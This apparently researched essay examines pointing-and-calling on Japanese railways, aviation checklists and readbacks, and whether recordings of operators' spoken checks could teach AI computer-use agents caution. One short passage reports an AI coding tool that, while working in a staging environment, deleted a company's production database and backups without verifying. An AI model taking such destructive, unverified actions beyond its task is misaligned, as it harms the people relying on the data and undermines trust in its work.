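# Spoken and Visible Checks: Pointing-and-Calling, Checklists, and the Recording of Operators' Caution

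## What an externalized check is and what recordings of skilled work leave out

Train drivers, pilots, surgeons and computer administrators check things before they act. A driver looks at the signal before pulling away, and an administrator makes sure that a file is the right one before deleting it. Most of this checking is a glance or a passing thought, so a bystander cannot tell whether it took place. Some trades also require the operator to point at the thing, say its state aloud, tick a box or type a confirmation. In pointing-and-calling, Japanese railway staff look at an object, point at it and say its state before they act. Airline pilots use spoken checklists in the cockpit. These practices are meant to prevent accidents. They may have a second use now that companies record people at computers to train AI systems, because a recording can capture a spoken or typed check but usually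 not a glance.

Suppose a database administrator wants to remove an old database from a test server, which holds practice data. The production server, which holds the data that customers depend on, has a database of the same name. The command is DROP DATABASE followed by the name. *DROP DATABASE*, the manual page for the command in the widely used database system PostgreSQL, warns that it "cannot be undone". The administrator types the command, glances at the terminal prompt (the text to the left of the cursor, which here includes the machine's name), sees that this is the test server, and presses Enter. A recording of the session includes the command but doesn't show that the administrator checked the machine's name.

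Kelly (2009), in *Adding the host name to the PgSQL shell*, a message to a PostgreSQL mailing list, described working on a development server and a production server and "always double-checking myself" to be on the right one. Kelly's prompt showed the name of a database but not the machine. The database name is little help when dropping a database, because PostgreSQL refuses to drop a database while the operator has it open, so the prompt must show the name of a different one. Another user pointed Kelly to the setting that adds the host name, which made the check easier, but looking at the prompt still left no record.

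### Check, externalized check, call

A check is an act of looking or testing whose result can change what the operator does next. The administrator's glance at the prompt is a check because seeing the word "production" would have stopped them from pressing Enter. If they had glanced at the prompt while already pressing the key, the glance would not have been a check.

A tacit check is a glance or a thought that leaves no event in a recording. An externalized check is one that a rule requires the operator to make perceptible by pointing, speaking, ticking or typing. The call is the operator's spoken or written statement of what they checked and what they found, such as "prompt reads test-2, not production".

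Externalizing a check can do three things. It can make the operator carry out the check, because an administrator who must say the machine's name has to find out what it is. It can let another person correct the operator. It can also leave a record to consult later.

The second and third are easy to confuse, but an airliner's cockpit shows the difference. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins traces the speeds that two pilots need for a landing from a printed card into speech and then onto small movable markers on the rim of each pilot's airspeed dial. One pilot reads the values aloud. The other reads them back while setting the markers, so the first pilot hears which values the colleague is using and can object. But Hutchins calls the spoken number "ephemeral", because a pilot who isn't listening at that moment misses it. The markers stay where the pilots put them, and either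 pilot can look at them a quarter of an hour later.

So the three functions don't always occur together. An administrator who works alone and says the machine's name to an empty room gets only the first. A colleague at the next desk adds the second, and a running microphone adds the third. If workers who call their checks make fewer errors, that is evidence for the first function, or for the second if somebody was listening, but not evidence that a recording of their calls is useful to a model. The trace also depends on the first function having worked, since a recording of somebody saying "test server" without having looked is worse than a recording with no call at all.

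### Four things that resemble it

An interlock blocks an act whether or not the operator is paying attention. In PostgreSQL, for example, DROP DATABASE fails if anyone else is connected to the database, unless the operator adds the FORCE option. This would probably protect a busy production server from a careless administrator, but it would not protect a production server that nobody else was using. Interlocks are often the better protection, but they cover only the conditions their designers thought of, and an observer learns nothing from them about how a careful person decides.

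An automatic log leaves a trace of the work but involves no check, because software records each command without the operator doing anything differently. A careful administrator and a careless one who enter the same commands on the test server leave the same log, even if only the careful one checked which server it was.

Explanations given afterwards at least contain reasons, but they come too late to change the act. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 an AI coding tool deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that the tool had been working on a minor problem in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system. The Tom's Guide headline is the AI's own later account of what went wrong.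 That account may well be right, but it was composed to fit a known outcome.

Human experts also leave out much of what they do when asked to explain it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts whom researchers filmed teaching a cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews. Structured questioning raised the share of all steps they described from 44% to 66%. These percentages rest on only three surgeons and five decision steps, but the direction is what one would expect, because practice had made the decisions automatic and the experts did not notice that they were omitting them. An operator makes a call at the moment of the check, about one thing that the rule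 names in advance, and so relies much less on memory.

Finally, a second person can repeat the check. A colleague independently looks up which server the administrator is on and compares answers. This works even if no one can see or hear the administrator's own check. It may work better that way, because a colleague who has just heard "test server" is inclined to see a test server.

### Hard cases

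Conductors on the New York City Subway must point at a striped board opposite their window before they open the doors; if they can see the board, both ends of the train have reached the platform. This silent pointing is an externalized check without a call. An onlooker can see where the conductor looked, but has to infer from the doors opening what the conductor found. Pointing has a weakness as training data, because a recording of the screen doesn't show someone pointing at the monitor.

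A ticked box, by contrast, does contain a call, in about the shortest form possible. It means that the operator looked and found nothing wrong. It is also the easiest call to make without looking, which results in an unperformed check, one that the operator called or ticked but did not make. Fuller wording makes this somewhat less likely. Hutchins notes that a pilot may answer the checklist item on the speed markers before landing with "set on the left and cross-checked", but a more complete answer would name the actual speeds. The pilot would normally have to read the speeds to name them, but could still recite them from memory.

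The most awkward case is a command that prints the machine's name, which on many systems is `hostname`. An administrator who runs it and reads the name before deciding whether to delete a database has made a check, and any recording of the terminal will show it. The check is externalized in the strict sense only if a rule required it; if the administrator did it from habit, it is visible but neither tacit nor externalized. The name on the screen is not a call, because the machine printed it and the administrator may not have read it. If the administrator puts `hostname` and the deletion command on one line, so that the second runs straight after the first, the recording contains the same words in the same order. No check has been made, however, because the database is deleted whatever name appears, before anyone can read it.

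An operator can also run a genuine check on the wrong machine. A terminal on a laptop can be connected to a database on a server in another building, and `hostname` typed on the laptop will then give the laptop's name rather than the server's.

### What a recording holds

An agent is a language model that acts in software through commands, clicks or keystrokes. Developers can teach it partly by example, using recordings of people doing tasks, known as demonstration data. Developers recruit people to make some of these recordings. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 such tasks on ordinary desktop computers. Other recordings come from daily work. Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, reported in April that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training.

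Imitation learning means training a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. With language models it takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a great deal of text continues its training on examples of the desired output. Wang and colleagues write the agent's task as

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

which is the probability of the next action aᵢ, given the instruction I and all the states s and actions a up to that point. A state is in practice a screenshot. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the action the person took. Whatever the person looked at, remembered or ruled out plays no part in this, unless it also shows up in a screenshot or as an action.

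How much shows up depends on the recording and on what developers do with it afterwards. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the richer collections, about 55 hours of screen video at 30 frames per second with every click, drag, scroll and keystroke logged to the millisecond. It does not list eye movements among the recorded signals. An analyst might find the administrator's glance in such data as a half-second pause before Enter, but could not tell from the pause what the administrator was looking at, if anything.

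Processing then removes more detail. Wang and colleagues start with screen video and a full record of mouse and keyboard activity, which can yield thousands of tiny events per task, and compress it into a short series of actions. They keep only the start and end of each mouse movement. If an operator rested the cursor under the machine's name while reading it, that pause would be lost at this step. The compression is sensible because a model can do little with thousands of cursor positions, but it also discards signs that the operator was looking around.

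Terminal recordings get similar treatment. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gathered 80,870 recordings that programmers had shared publicly and turned some of them into test tasks for agents. They discarded recordings that contained destructive commands, such as mass deletion, and sessions that consisted mostly of listing or displaying files. They stripped typos, failed attempts and redundant commands from the rest. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but they were not designed for training data. Cleaning training data by the same rules would remove the moments when a check matters most. It might well remove typed checks too, because a command that only prints the machine's name contributes nothing to the finished task.

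### Why the omission matters to a model

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that a learner that observes only part of what the expert observed can make wrong predictions about the policy behind the expert's behaviour. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates the problem. A two-armed robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block was outside its initial view. In one set of demonstrations, the human operator stood in the room, saw the block and sent the correct arm straight to it. In a second set, the operator shared the robot's view but knew beforehand where the block was. In the third, the operator first made the robot lean over and look, and chose an arm only after the block came into view.

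| Demonstrations | Trained robot chose the correct arm | Trained robot picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Operator saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Operator knew the position beforehand | 53% | 40% |
| Operator searched through the robot's camera | 100% | 60% |

Choosing between two arms at random would be right 50% of the time. The operators chose well in all three sets, but in two of them the data didn't include the reason for the choice. The experiment covers only one task and one robot model, with 30 trials per condition, but the 47-point gap between the last two rows is far too large to be due to chance.

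The administrator's case is only partly like the robot's. If the administrator knows the server from a sticker on the monitor or a message on a phone, the recording lacks that fact, and a model has to guess as the robot did. If the machine's name is in the prompt, the recording includes it but doesn't show that the decision depended on it. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this second problem with a car whose dashboard has a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. A model trained on video that includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the lamp is on and never learn to look at the traffic light, even though the video shows both.

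To capture the glances that ordinary recordings leave out, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked the eyes of people playing Atari games and driving in a simulator, then trained a model to attend to the parts of the image where the person had looked. In the driving simulator, the method's gain over plain imitation was 76% larger than that of the next best method. What counts as tacit therefore depends on the recording equipment. However, an eye tracker does not record what the person concluded from a glance, and most people who demonstrate computer work do not use one.

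A spoken or typed call needs only a microphone or a line of text to record, and it includes the operator's conclusion. A rule could require demonstrators to state, before every destructive command (one that deletes or overwrites something they cannot easily restore), which machine they are on and how they know. This might put the missing caution into the data, so that an agent trained on them looks before it deletes. It could also produce an agent that has learned only to say "prompt reads test-2" at the right moment. The robot that always chose the correct arm had learned from demonstrations of the search itself, with the block coming into view on camera. The Maniformer experiments did not test what happens when the demonstrations contain only an operator's statement that the block is on the left.

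## Pointing-and-calling on Japanese railways

Japanese railways required crews to state their checks aloud long before anyone recorded operators to train a model. The purpose was safety, so researchers study whether pointing-and-calling reduces operators' errors.

### The movement

A train driver approaching a sign for a speed limit that starts in 500 metres looks at the sign, points at it with an outstretched arm and index finger, and says "Limit 65 Distance 500" before touching the controls. IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, gives this example and another in which the driver, at a station, points at the timetable and reads out the departure time to the second.

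Other workplaces teach a more elaborate version. *ＫＹＴの手法*, a labour ministry (MHLW) manual for social care staff, illustrates it with drawings. The worker looks at the object, puts the left hand on the hip, and points at it with the right index finger, arm outstretched, while naming the thing to be checked. The worker then draws the hand back to the ear while considering whether everything really is in order. If it is, the worker brings the arm down towards the object and says "yoshi" ("good").

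The worker draws the hand back after looking at the item but before saying whether it is in the correct state. A worker who finds a valve shut when it should be open can stop at this point.

Some calls, such as "Limit 65", include the value that the driver read. Others name the object but give only a verdict on it. The Japan Times gives the example of an East Japan Railway Company (JR East) conductor who says "Ten-car stop position, OK" after making sure that the train is in the right place. Workers also vary the gesture. MHLW suggests that care staff who cannot shout in front of residents touch the object silently instead.

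### From two voices to one

The practice began as an exchange between two people. According to a story that The Japan Times retold in 2008, a steam-train driver named Yasoichi Hori was losing his sight in the early 1900s and worried about passing a signal by mistake. He called out each signal to the fireman, who confirmed it by calling back. The story may be a legend, but by 1913 a railway manual prescribed "call and response" for engine crews.

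Crews began pointing as well as calling in the late 1920s, according to *Pointing and Calling*, a history by Nishiue, a former conductor. The national railway did not make pointing at signals compulsory until 1970.

The fireman could contradict a driver who had misread a signal. A conductor alone at the back of a modern train has nobody to correct a mistake, so the call can only help by affecting the person who makes it. Almost all the experiments on pointing-and-calling study people doing it alone.

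The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association (JISHA) has taught the method to other industries since the 1980s, and workers now use it in factories, on building sites and in hospitals. Railways in China, Taiwan and Indonesia adopted it too. Chinese crews point with two fingers and raise a forearm upright when they finish a check. Indonesia's national railway introduced its version after a reform of the company in 2015.

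North American transit systems mostly adopted the pointing without the call. New York began requiring conductors to point at the striped boards in 1996, after a series of incidents in which doors opened in the tunnel. Toronto began requiring subway guards to point at a green triangle on the platform wall after cases of doors opening on the wrong side. GO Transit, Toronto's commuter railway, adopted both pointing and calling in 2021. Its staff point towards each end of the train and announce that the platform is clear.

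The method has spread little outside Japan. Kazumi Tabata of JISHA told The Japan Times that Europe and the United States had put more effort into changing machinery and systems, while Japan had put more into operators' accuracy.

### Where "85% fewer errors" comes from

Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita published the earliest known experiment in 1965. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) summarises its design. Participants saw one of five visual signals at a time, in random order, and responded to it. Before responding, they pointed and called, only pointed, only called, or did neither. Pointing and calling together significantly reduced errors.

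The first experiment in Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto's *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (1996) built on this design and again found fewer errors with pointing-and-calling. Their second experiment found that it also reduced responses triggered by an improper signal.

Trainers and journalists usually cite neither paper. They cite four error rates:

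| Before pressing the button, participants | Wrong presses per 100 | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing | 2.38 | |
| called only | 1.0 | 58% fewer |
| pointed only | 0.75 | 68% fewer |
| pointed and called | 0.38 | 84% fewer |

MHLW credits these rates to the Railway Technical Research Institute (RTRI), the research body of Japan's railways, with the date 1994. A leaflet from the ministry's office in Gifu, *「危険予知活動(ＫＹＫ)」について*, has the same numbers and credit. The Japan Times got its figures from Tabata, who also attributed them to RTRI. None of them names a publication.

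The figures probably come from the first experiment in the 1996 paper. Haga and colleagues followed the 1965 design, which had the same four conditions as the table, and an experiment from 1994 could easily have been published in 1996. This is an inference, as the training material does not link the figures to the paper.

The ministry's material also omits the number of button presses, but it can be estimated from the rates. If participants pressed the button 800 times in each condition, 19, 8, 6 and 3 mistakes would give exactly these four figures after rounding. A multiple of 800 would fit equally well. If 800 is right, the comparison rests on 36 mistakes. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between 19 and 3, but it could easily explain the gap between 6 for pointing alone and 3 for both together. There would then be little evidence for the advice that people must do both.

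The 84% reduction, usually rounded to "almost 85 percent", was in wrong button presses in a simple laboratory task, in which people who took no precautions made a mistake about once in 42 presses. The experiment did not measure workplace errors, but people apply the figure to them. 99% Invisible's *Through the Motions*, an article about Japanese rail workers, quotes the claim that the technique "reduces workplace errors by up to 85 percent".

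Railway work differs from the laboratory task in at least two ways. Telling a red signal from a green one is easy, so crews rarely get it wrong. Crews can also forget to make the check, which is less likely in a laboratory, where someone has just told participants to make it. A method that can remove five-sixths of errors when people use it doesn't help when they forget to use it. Nishiue describes giving the departure signal a minute early, without having called the departure time, soon after starting to work alone as a conductor. The driver noticed and waited.

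### Why it might work

MLIT's *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), a newsletter from Japan's transport ministry, lists five ways pointing and calling might prevent errors and describes an experiment that RTRI ran on each. Participants did the tasks both with and without pointing or calling, and RTRI varied the order so that practice would not distort the comparison. Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, also report five experiments on five such functions. Other researchers have tested some of the same ideas, with more mixed results.

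The most obvious idea is that pointing guides the eyes. In *指差しが眼球運動に及ぼす効果* (2007), Haga reported an experiment in which 20 students wore eye trackers in front of a large screen. A triangle or a square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of six frames to the left and right of the centre. A second shape then appeared in the centre, and the students clicked a mouse if the two shapes matched. Half had to point at every shape, and the other half kept still. Nobody was allowed to speak, so the experiment tested pointing alone.

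The students' gaze reached the first shape in 95.7% of trials when they pointed, compared with 75.2% when they did not. It also stayed there longer when they pointed, for 0.45 seconds rather than 0.37. When their gaze fell short of the shape, it landed closer if they were pointing.

None of this improved the students' answers, of which 97% were correct with pointing and 98% without. Haga had made the task easy enough to solve without looking closely, and so expected no improvement, but did expect the students who pointed to be better at noticing something odd. In the last of the 60 trials, the first shape was a triangle with a gap at its tip. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who kept still. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a real benefit. But seven students pointed at the triangle without noticing the gap, so pointing at a thing and looking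 at it do not guarantee that a person notices its condition.

Pointing seems to help when the visual task is harder. In RTRI's experiment, 29 people counted dots scattered over sheets of paper under time pressure, and they counted more accurately when they pointed. Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*, asked 16 participants to decide quickly whether a particular drug was among four displayed names. Pointing made them look longer and more often at each name, but it reduced their errors only when the display contained a single similar name. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that pointing helps when people make relatively many errors without it.

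Calling might work by fixing information in memory. Takahashi and Haga (2003) tested this in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* with 16 students and a mock control panel. An instruction, such as "1A motor" with the setting 1954 revolutions per minute, appeared for four seconds. The students either pointed at it and read it aloud or read it silently with their hands on their thighs. After a distracting task of 1 or 30 seconds, they had to find the right machine among 16 that differed only in their model numbers, and then type in the setting.

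The students made fewer errors when they had pointed and called, but they improved only at recalling the setting. They were no better at recognising which machine to operate. Some felt that pointing and calling had made it harder to remember. This is discouraging for the administrator with two databases of the same name, who has to pick the right machine. The parallel is loose, however, because the students called out the instruction and did not call out the machine itself just before operating it.

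RTRI found that calling can harm memory. In its experiment, 48 participants watched a series of coloured circles and pressed the matching button for each. After about 11 circles, they had to say whether the last colour matched an earlier one. Calling the colours aloud improved their answers about the circle just before the last but worsened those about the circle three places back. MLIT concludes that people probably do better at their own pace when a task is complicated and unfamiliar.

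Shinohara and colleagues studied a different use of memory, recalling the right rule. Twenty adults judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, and a cue just before each pair indicated which rule applied. When the rule changed from trial to trial, participants responded faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out.

Participants' accuracy did not change, but they gave only 199 wrong answers in 7,992, which left little room for improvement. They responded faster with pointing and calling, but this doesn't mean they finished the whole task sooner, because the method also affected how long they took to prepare before the digits appeared. They did not find the work more demanding when they pointed and called.

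Hearing one's own voice might expose a mistake in time to stop it. RTRI tested this with 118 people, its largest group. Circles appeared one per second, and participants had to press a button for each black circle but not for the white ones that interrupted the series. They mistakenly pressed for white circles less often when they called the circles aloud. Of these tasks, this one most resembles an administrator pressing Enter out of habit.

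Pointing and calling take time, though, and the delay might explain much of the benefit. Haga notes that the reaction times in the 1996 experiments support this idea to some extent. RTRI tested it more directly by having 25 people choose the larger of two numbers, judging sometimes by value and sometimes by print size, when the two conflicted. Pointing reduced errors in this task. When RTRI instead had people focus on the task for one second before answering, the error rate was about the same as with pointing. Pointing may still be the more practical rule, because a supervisor can see whether someone has pointed but can hardly tell whether they are paying attention.

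The last idea is that moving the arm and speaking keep people alert. IEEE EMBS describes an experiment in which five people drove in a simulator while sensors measured blood flow in the front of the brain. Blood flow increased most when they pointed at traffic signals and called them, and less when they only pointed, only called or read silently. The sample was very small, and increased blood flow does not show that people make fewer errors.

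In RTRI's test of alertness, about 20 people watched a screen for an hour, ignored a steady series of dummy signals and pressed a button when a rare target appeared. In the second half-hour, which RTRI analysed, people who pointed with a slightly extended arm and spoke at a moderate volume made fewer errors than people who did neither. People who pointed with a straight arm and called loudly made more errors than people who did neither, which MLIT attributes to fatigue. Yet the same newsletter recommends a straight arm and a loud voice when workers are likely to drift off.

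### What it costs

Pointing and calling takes longer than glancing, and the extra time grows with the number of things to check. Shinohara and colleagues describe Japanese workplaces where operators must call so many signals that they become tired and rushed, which may lead them to make errors. They also regard the method as unsuitable wherever speed matters more than accuracy.

Directing the gaze tightly can be a drawback. Miyazawa, Nakahira and Okamoto (2016), in *自動車発進時に指差呼称を用いた場合の眼球運動とエラー防止効果の測定*, point out that the railway evidence concerns tasks with a few targets and ample time to look at them. A car driver pulling away has to watch several mirrors and the road ahead, and a pedestrian may appear anywhere. They therefore planned an experiment in which targets would sometimes appear where the driver was not pointing, and predicted slower reactions and more misses there. Similarly, an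 administrator who calls the machine's name might overlook a warning in another window.

Time pressure changes how people point and call. In *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita first confirmed that people who pointed and called still made fewer errors on a matching task when they were short of time. A second experiment treated pointing, calling and turning to look squarely at the text as separate acts. Under time pressure, participants kept pointing and calling to the end, but later in the task they began to leave out the looking, which is the part an observer would find hardest to see.

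Sudo and Kiyohara (2020), in *製造作業における「指差呼称」法と疲労度の関連*, measured workers' fatigue at a Japanese drug factory. Thirty workers pointed and called as usual for ten working days, then, after a five-day break, did it three times as often for another ten. At the end of each day they rated their fatigue on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second period mental fatigue was higher by 3.9 points, eye fatigue by 2.9 and arm fatigue by 2.4. These are small increases for a threefold rise in calls. Because all the workers did the more frequent calling second, part of the increase might have had another cause, such as a tiring few weeks.

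### Evidence from workplaces

Sudo and Kiyohara also counted human errors, including near misses, and recorded none in either period. This is almost no evidence about whether extra calls prevent errors, because the factory normally reports only one or two accidents, five or six lesser incidents and about ten near misses a year, or fewer than one event in ten working days. Even if more calls halved that total, distinguishing the drop from chance would take more than a year of data under each condition. According to Sudo and Kiyohara, all earlier studies of the method's effectiveness had used screens or simulated work, and theirs was the first to intervene on a real drug production line.

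The field evidence is very limited. None of the studies described here compares the errors of train crews who point and call with those of similar crews who do not. Nishiue writes of "noticeable success in reducing errors" on the New York subway, but gives no figures.

The International Railway Safety Council's *The preventive measures against increasing crew's mistakes and the human resource development* (2017) reports that handling errors by conductors in JR East's Tokyo branch rose from 294 in 2012 to 340 in 2013 and 413 in 2014. Most involved closing the doors too early or without the proper signal. JR East's conductors make a call just before they sound the door-closing bell, The Japan Times reported in 2008. The counts include no comparison group or number of departures, so they cannot show that the calls failed. They do show that errors can increase at a railway that uses pointing-and-calling,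 even at a moment when a call is supposed to prevent them.

Outside the railways, many workers who are supposed to point and call don't do it. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, watched a bridge repair site in Osaka for a day and saw no one point and call during any of the 70 tasks that called for it. In a survey at sites in Osaka and Fukushima, every worker knew the method and about 70% had been trained in it. Their more common reasons for not using it were that nobody around them did, that they were in a hurry or that the job was short. Fewer said that it was embarrassing or a nuisance.

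Hamaguchi then trained the workers and taught their supervisors to praise those who pointed and called and to scold those who did not. At the Osaka site, where Hamaguchi also coached people in person, workers pointed and called for about 90% of the relevant tasks roughly six weeks after the training. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they did so for about 60%. By then Hamaguchi was watching from a nearby pavement instead of inside the site, which may account for some of the drop. None of the groups' questionnaire responses changed significantly.

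The use of pointing-and-calling is similarly uneven in hospitals. In Kyoto University Hospital's 2016 survey of its own units, *確認不足によるエラーに対するアンケート結果*, 26 nursing units replied that most of their staff pointed and called, and one replied that hardly any did. Among the clinical departments, 8 replied that most did and 17 that hardly any did.

MLIT suggests, plausibly, that the habit is hard to keep up because most checks at work are easy and find nothing wrong, so workers never notice the errors that the method prevents. RTRI responded with software that lets train crews experience the laboratory effects for themselves. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012), in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, report that crews were more convinced of the method after using the software. Crews could become more convinced, however, without making fewer errors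 on the job.

Kuratomo and Kikuchi (2026), in *車掌の安全確認時における視線行動の分析と熟練度による比較*, recorded the gaze of novice and expert conductors during safety checks in a virtual station. The experts concentrated more than the novices on the direction of the first car. Just before departure, they looked more often at the area most important for departure. Kuratomo and Kikuchi did not test pointing-and-calling, but their result suggests that part of a conductor's skill lies in shifting attention as departure approaches. If a rule required conductors to point at the same few objects at every station, their pointing would not record that part of their skill.

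## Checklists and readbacks spoken between people

An airline pilot usually has a colleague who can notice a mistaken call, unlike a conductor working alone. One pilot reads out each item on a checklist, and another looks at the control and answers. Air traffic controllers listen as pilots repeat the instructions they were given, and surgical teams pause before the first cut to agree aloud on the patient and the operation. Researchers have studied these practices in real work as well as in simulators, so there is more field evidence on them than on pointing-and-calling, though that evidence is mixed.

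### The crash of the Model 299

On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, a four-engine prototype bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio. Its nose rose far too steeply, and at about 300 feet it stalled and fell back onto the field. The pilot, Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) reports that an Army board traced the crash to a locked elevator, the hinged part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down.

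Crews lock such surfaces on the ground so that wind doesn't damage them. On earlier aircraft the lock was a piece of wood with a red streamer, which anyone walking past could see. The Model 299's locks were inside, and the pilots had to release them from the cockpit. Samuel, in *30 Oct 1935*, reports that the copilot, Donald Putt, said neither pilot had released them.

The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would have discovered the lock in time once the take-off had begun. Moving the controls beforehand would normally have revealed it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crew apparently did not do this, but Putt remembered that they "moved the controls" after running up the engines. Any such check left no trace, so nobody can now tell which account is right.

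Air Corps staff then wrote checklists for use at take-off, in flight, before landing and after landing. The idea was older, although popular accounts often treat this as the invention of the checklist. In 1911 Benjamin Foulois wrote an Army rule that the pilot and a mechanic must each inspect the aircraft independently before every flight, and that the mechanic must then report to the pilot. A British squadron's 1918 notes on the Bristol Fighter listed the temperatures and pressures to look for. Pilots usually had to learn such lists by heart, and in the Royal Air Force they still did in 1937. After the 1935 crash, crews increasingly had a written list in the cockpit.

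### Two ways to use a list

In their report for NASA, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) distinguish two ways of working through a checklist. In one, the do-list, the crew set up the aircraft by following the card. One pilot reads "flaps" (wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed), and the other moves the lever and announces the new position, "flaps 15".

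Challenge and response starts from an aircraft that the crew believe is already set up:

1. The pilots set the controls from memory.
2. One pilot reads an item from the card, which is the challenge.
3. Both pilots look at the control and its indicator.
4. The other pilot states what they found, which is the response.
5. The first pilot reads the next item.

A crew that sets the flaps from memory and then checks them against the card has two chances to get them right. With a do-list the crew has only one chance, and if an interruption makes them skip a line, they have no later step at which to check for it. Both methods allow one pilot to watch the other, although some airlines gave this up when they moved from three-pilot to two-pilot cockpits and let one pilot both challenge and respond during parts of the flight.

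Most airlines in 1990 used challenge and response, often with a do-list for a few tasks such as starting the engines. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) calls the first kind a "verification list" and the second a "do list". The difference matters when reading evidence about checklists, because a do-list mainly helps people who may not remember the steps, while a verification list is for people who know the steps, have probably just done them, and expect to find nothing wrong.

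### What crews did with the list

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one US airline from the cockpit observer's seat, on 72 flights lasting about 140 hours in total. The crews did not know what the observers were looking for. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched accident and incident reports. Their study shows what crews do with checklists but not how common each kind of misuse is, because the researchers took no notes during the flights and did not try to estimate frequencies. *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), a journal paper, summarises the study.

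Some pilots recited the list from memory. At night they took the card out of its slot but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without taking it out. One flight engineer ran every checklist on a trip from memory, with the card stuck in a crack at the edge of the instrument panel.

Other crews read the card, but the pilot who read the challenges kept looking at the list and did not also check the control. The pilot who responded often gave the correct answer as soon as the challenge came, without looking, particularly when busy on the approach to landing. Some crews also called several items together and answered them together, so they had to remember which ones they had covered.

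Several pilots seem to have known that this was weak protection. They gave all the responses first and then looked at the controls, or ran through a checklist in their heads just before take-off. These silent checks may have been more careful than the spoken ones. A cockpit recording would include all the calls, but not the checks that the pilots trusted.

Interruptions caused a different problem. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The wing tanks were empty, but the centre tank still held enough fuel for the rest of the flight. At this airline, one pilot did the climb checklist alone, and it included switching on the centre tank's pumps. The first officer had stopped partway through to wait for a command about the flaps, then had to change radio frequency, and probably skipped the pumps when returning to the list. The crew restarted the engines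 at 12,000 feet.

A crew can also fail to start a checklist. Pilots often use something they see or hear as a reminder to start one, such as the closing of the passenger doors. Before Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed at Detroit in 1987, new weather and runway information interrupted the crew during the part of the taxi when the airline's pilots usually ran the taxi checklist. By the time they had dealt with it, they were in a part of the airport where nothing reminded them of the checklist, and they took off without extending the flaps.

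The Flight Safety Foundation cites a study of 37 major accidents in which US crews played a part between 1978 and 1990. Eight happened on take-off, and in six of those the crew had failed to carry out a checklist properly while taxiing. This is good evidence that such failures are dangerous, but it does not show how many accidents checklists prevent or how often crews make the same mistakes on flights that end safely. US regulations require airlines to use checklists, so there is no ordinary group of airline crews working without them for comparison.

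### Length, order and wording

A longer list covers more mistakes but gives crews more reason to rush it. Degani and Wiener found aircraft with 76 items on the checklist before engine start alone. Between engine start and take-off, one airline required 50 items on its Boeing 757s and another required 13. The airline with the shorter list relied on a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and warned of faults.

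Neither approach is clearly right. Pilots on short routes may run the lists up to ten times a day, and some then perform only the "killer items", their term for items whose omission can cause an accident on its own. Automatic warnings might replace the other items, but they can fail. Northwest 255 and a Delta Air Lines jet that crashed at Dallas in 1988 both had systems to warn of unextended flaps, and neither system sounded.

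Managers also add checklist items for reasons that have little to do with pilots. After flight attendants at one airline were twice still standing during landing, the regulator's inspector made pilots operate the "no smoking" sign, previously automatic, by hand as a signal to the cabin. Degani and Wiener warn that such additions can turn the checklist into a "dumping site" and make pilots take all of it less seriously.

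Degani and Wiener want responses to name the setting or value, as in "Altimeters—30.10". A pilot they quote thought this took no longer to say than "checked and set". They also recommend touching or pointing to each control. They seem to have based this on watching crews and on research on perception, and they don't mention Japanese pointing-and-calling. They advise putting critical items early, because an interruption becomes more likely as the list goes on, and having pilots announce when they have finished.

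A paper card doesn't show which items the crew have completed, but some devices do. Mechanical checklists have slides that cover finished items, and some computers detect the state of the aircraft automatically. Degani and Wiener describe a 1982 simulator experiment in which pilots made significantly fewer errors with a computer of this kind than with a paper list, but took longer. The experimenters expected training or a better keyboard to remove the delay.

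### The readback loop

Pilots and controllers cannot see each other's instruments, so they check instructions aloud. The controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign and gives an instruction. The pilot repeats the important parts, and the controller listens for differences and corrects them. A mistake in the repetition is called a readback error, and a controller's failure to correct it is called a hearback error.

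DLR (2023), the German aerospace research centre, gives an example in which a controller assigned an aircraft the radar code 2762 and the pilot read back 2761. A readback can only catch differences between what the controller said and what the pilot repeated. If the controller assigns the wrong code and the pilot repeats it correctly, the readback will not reveal the error.

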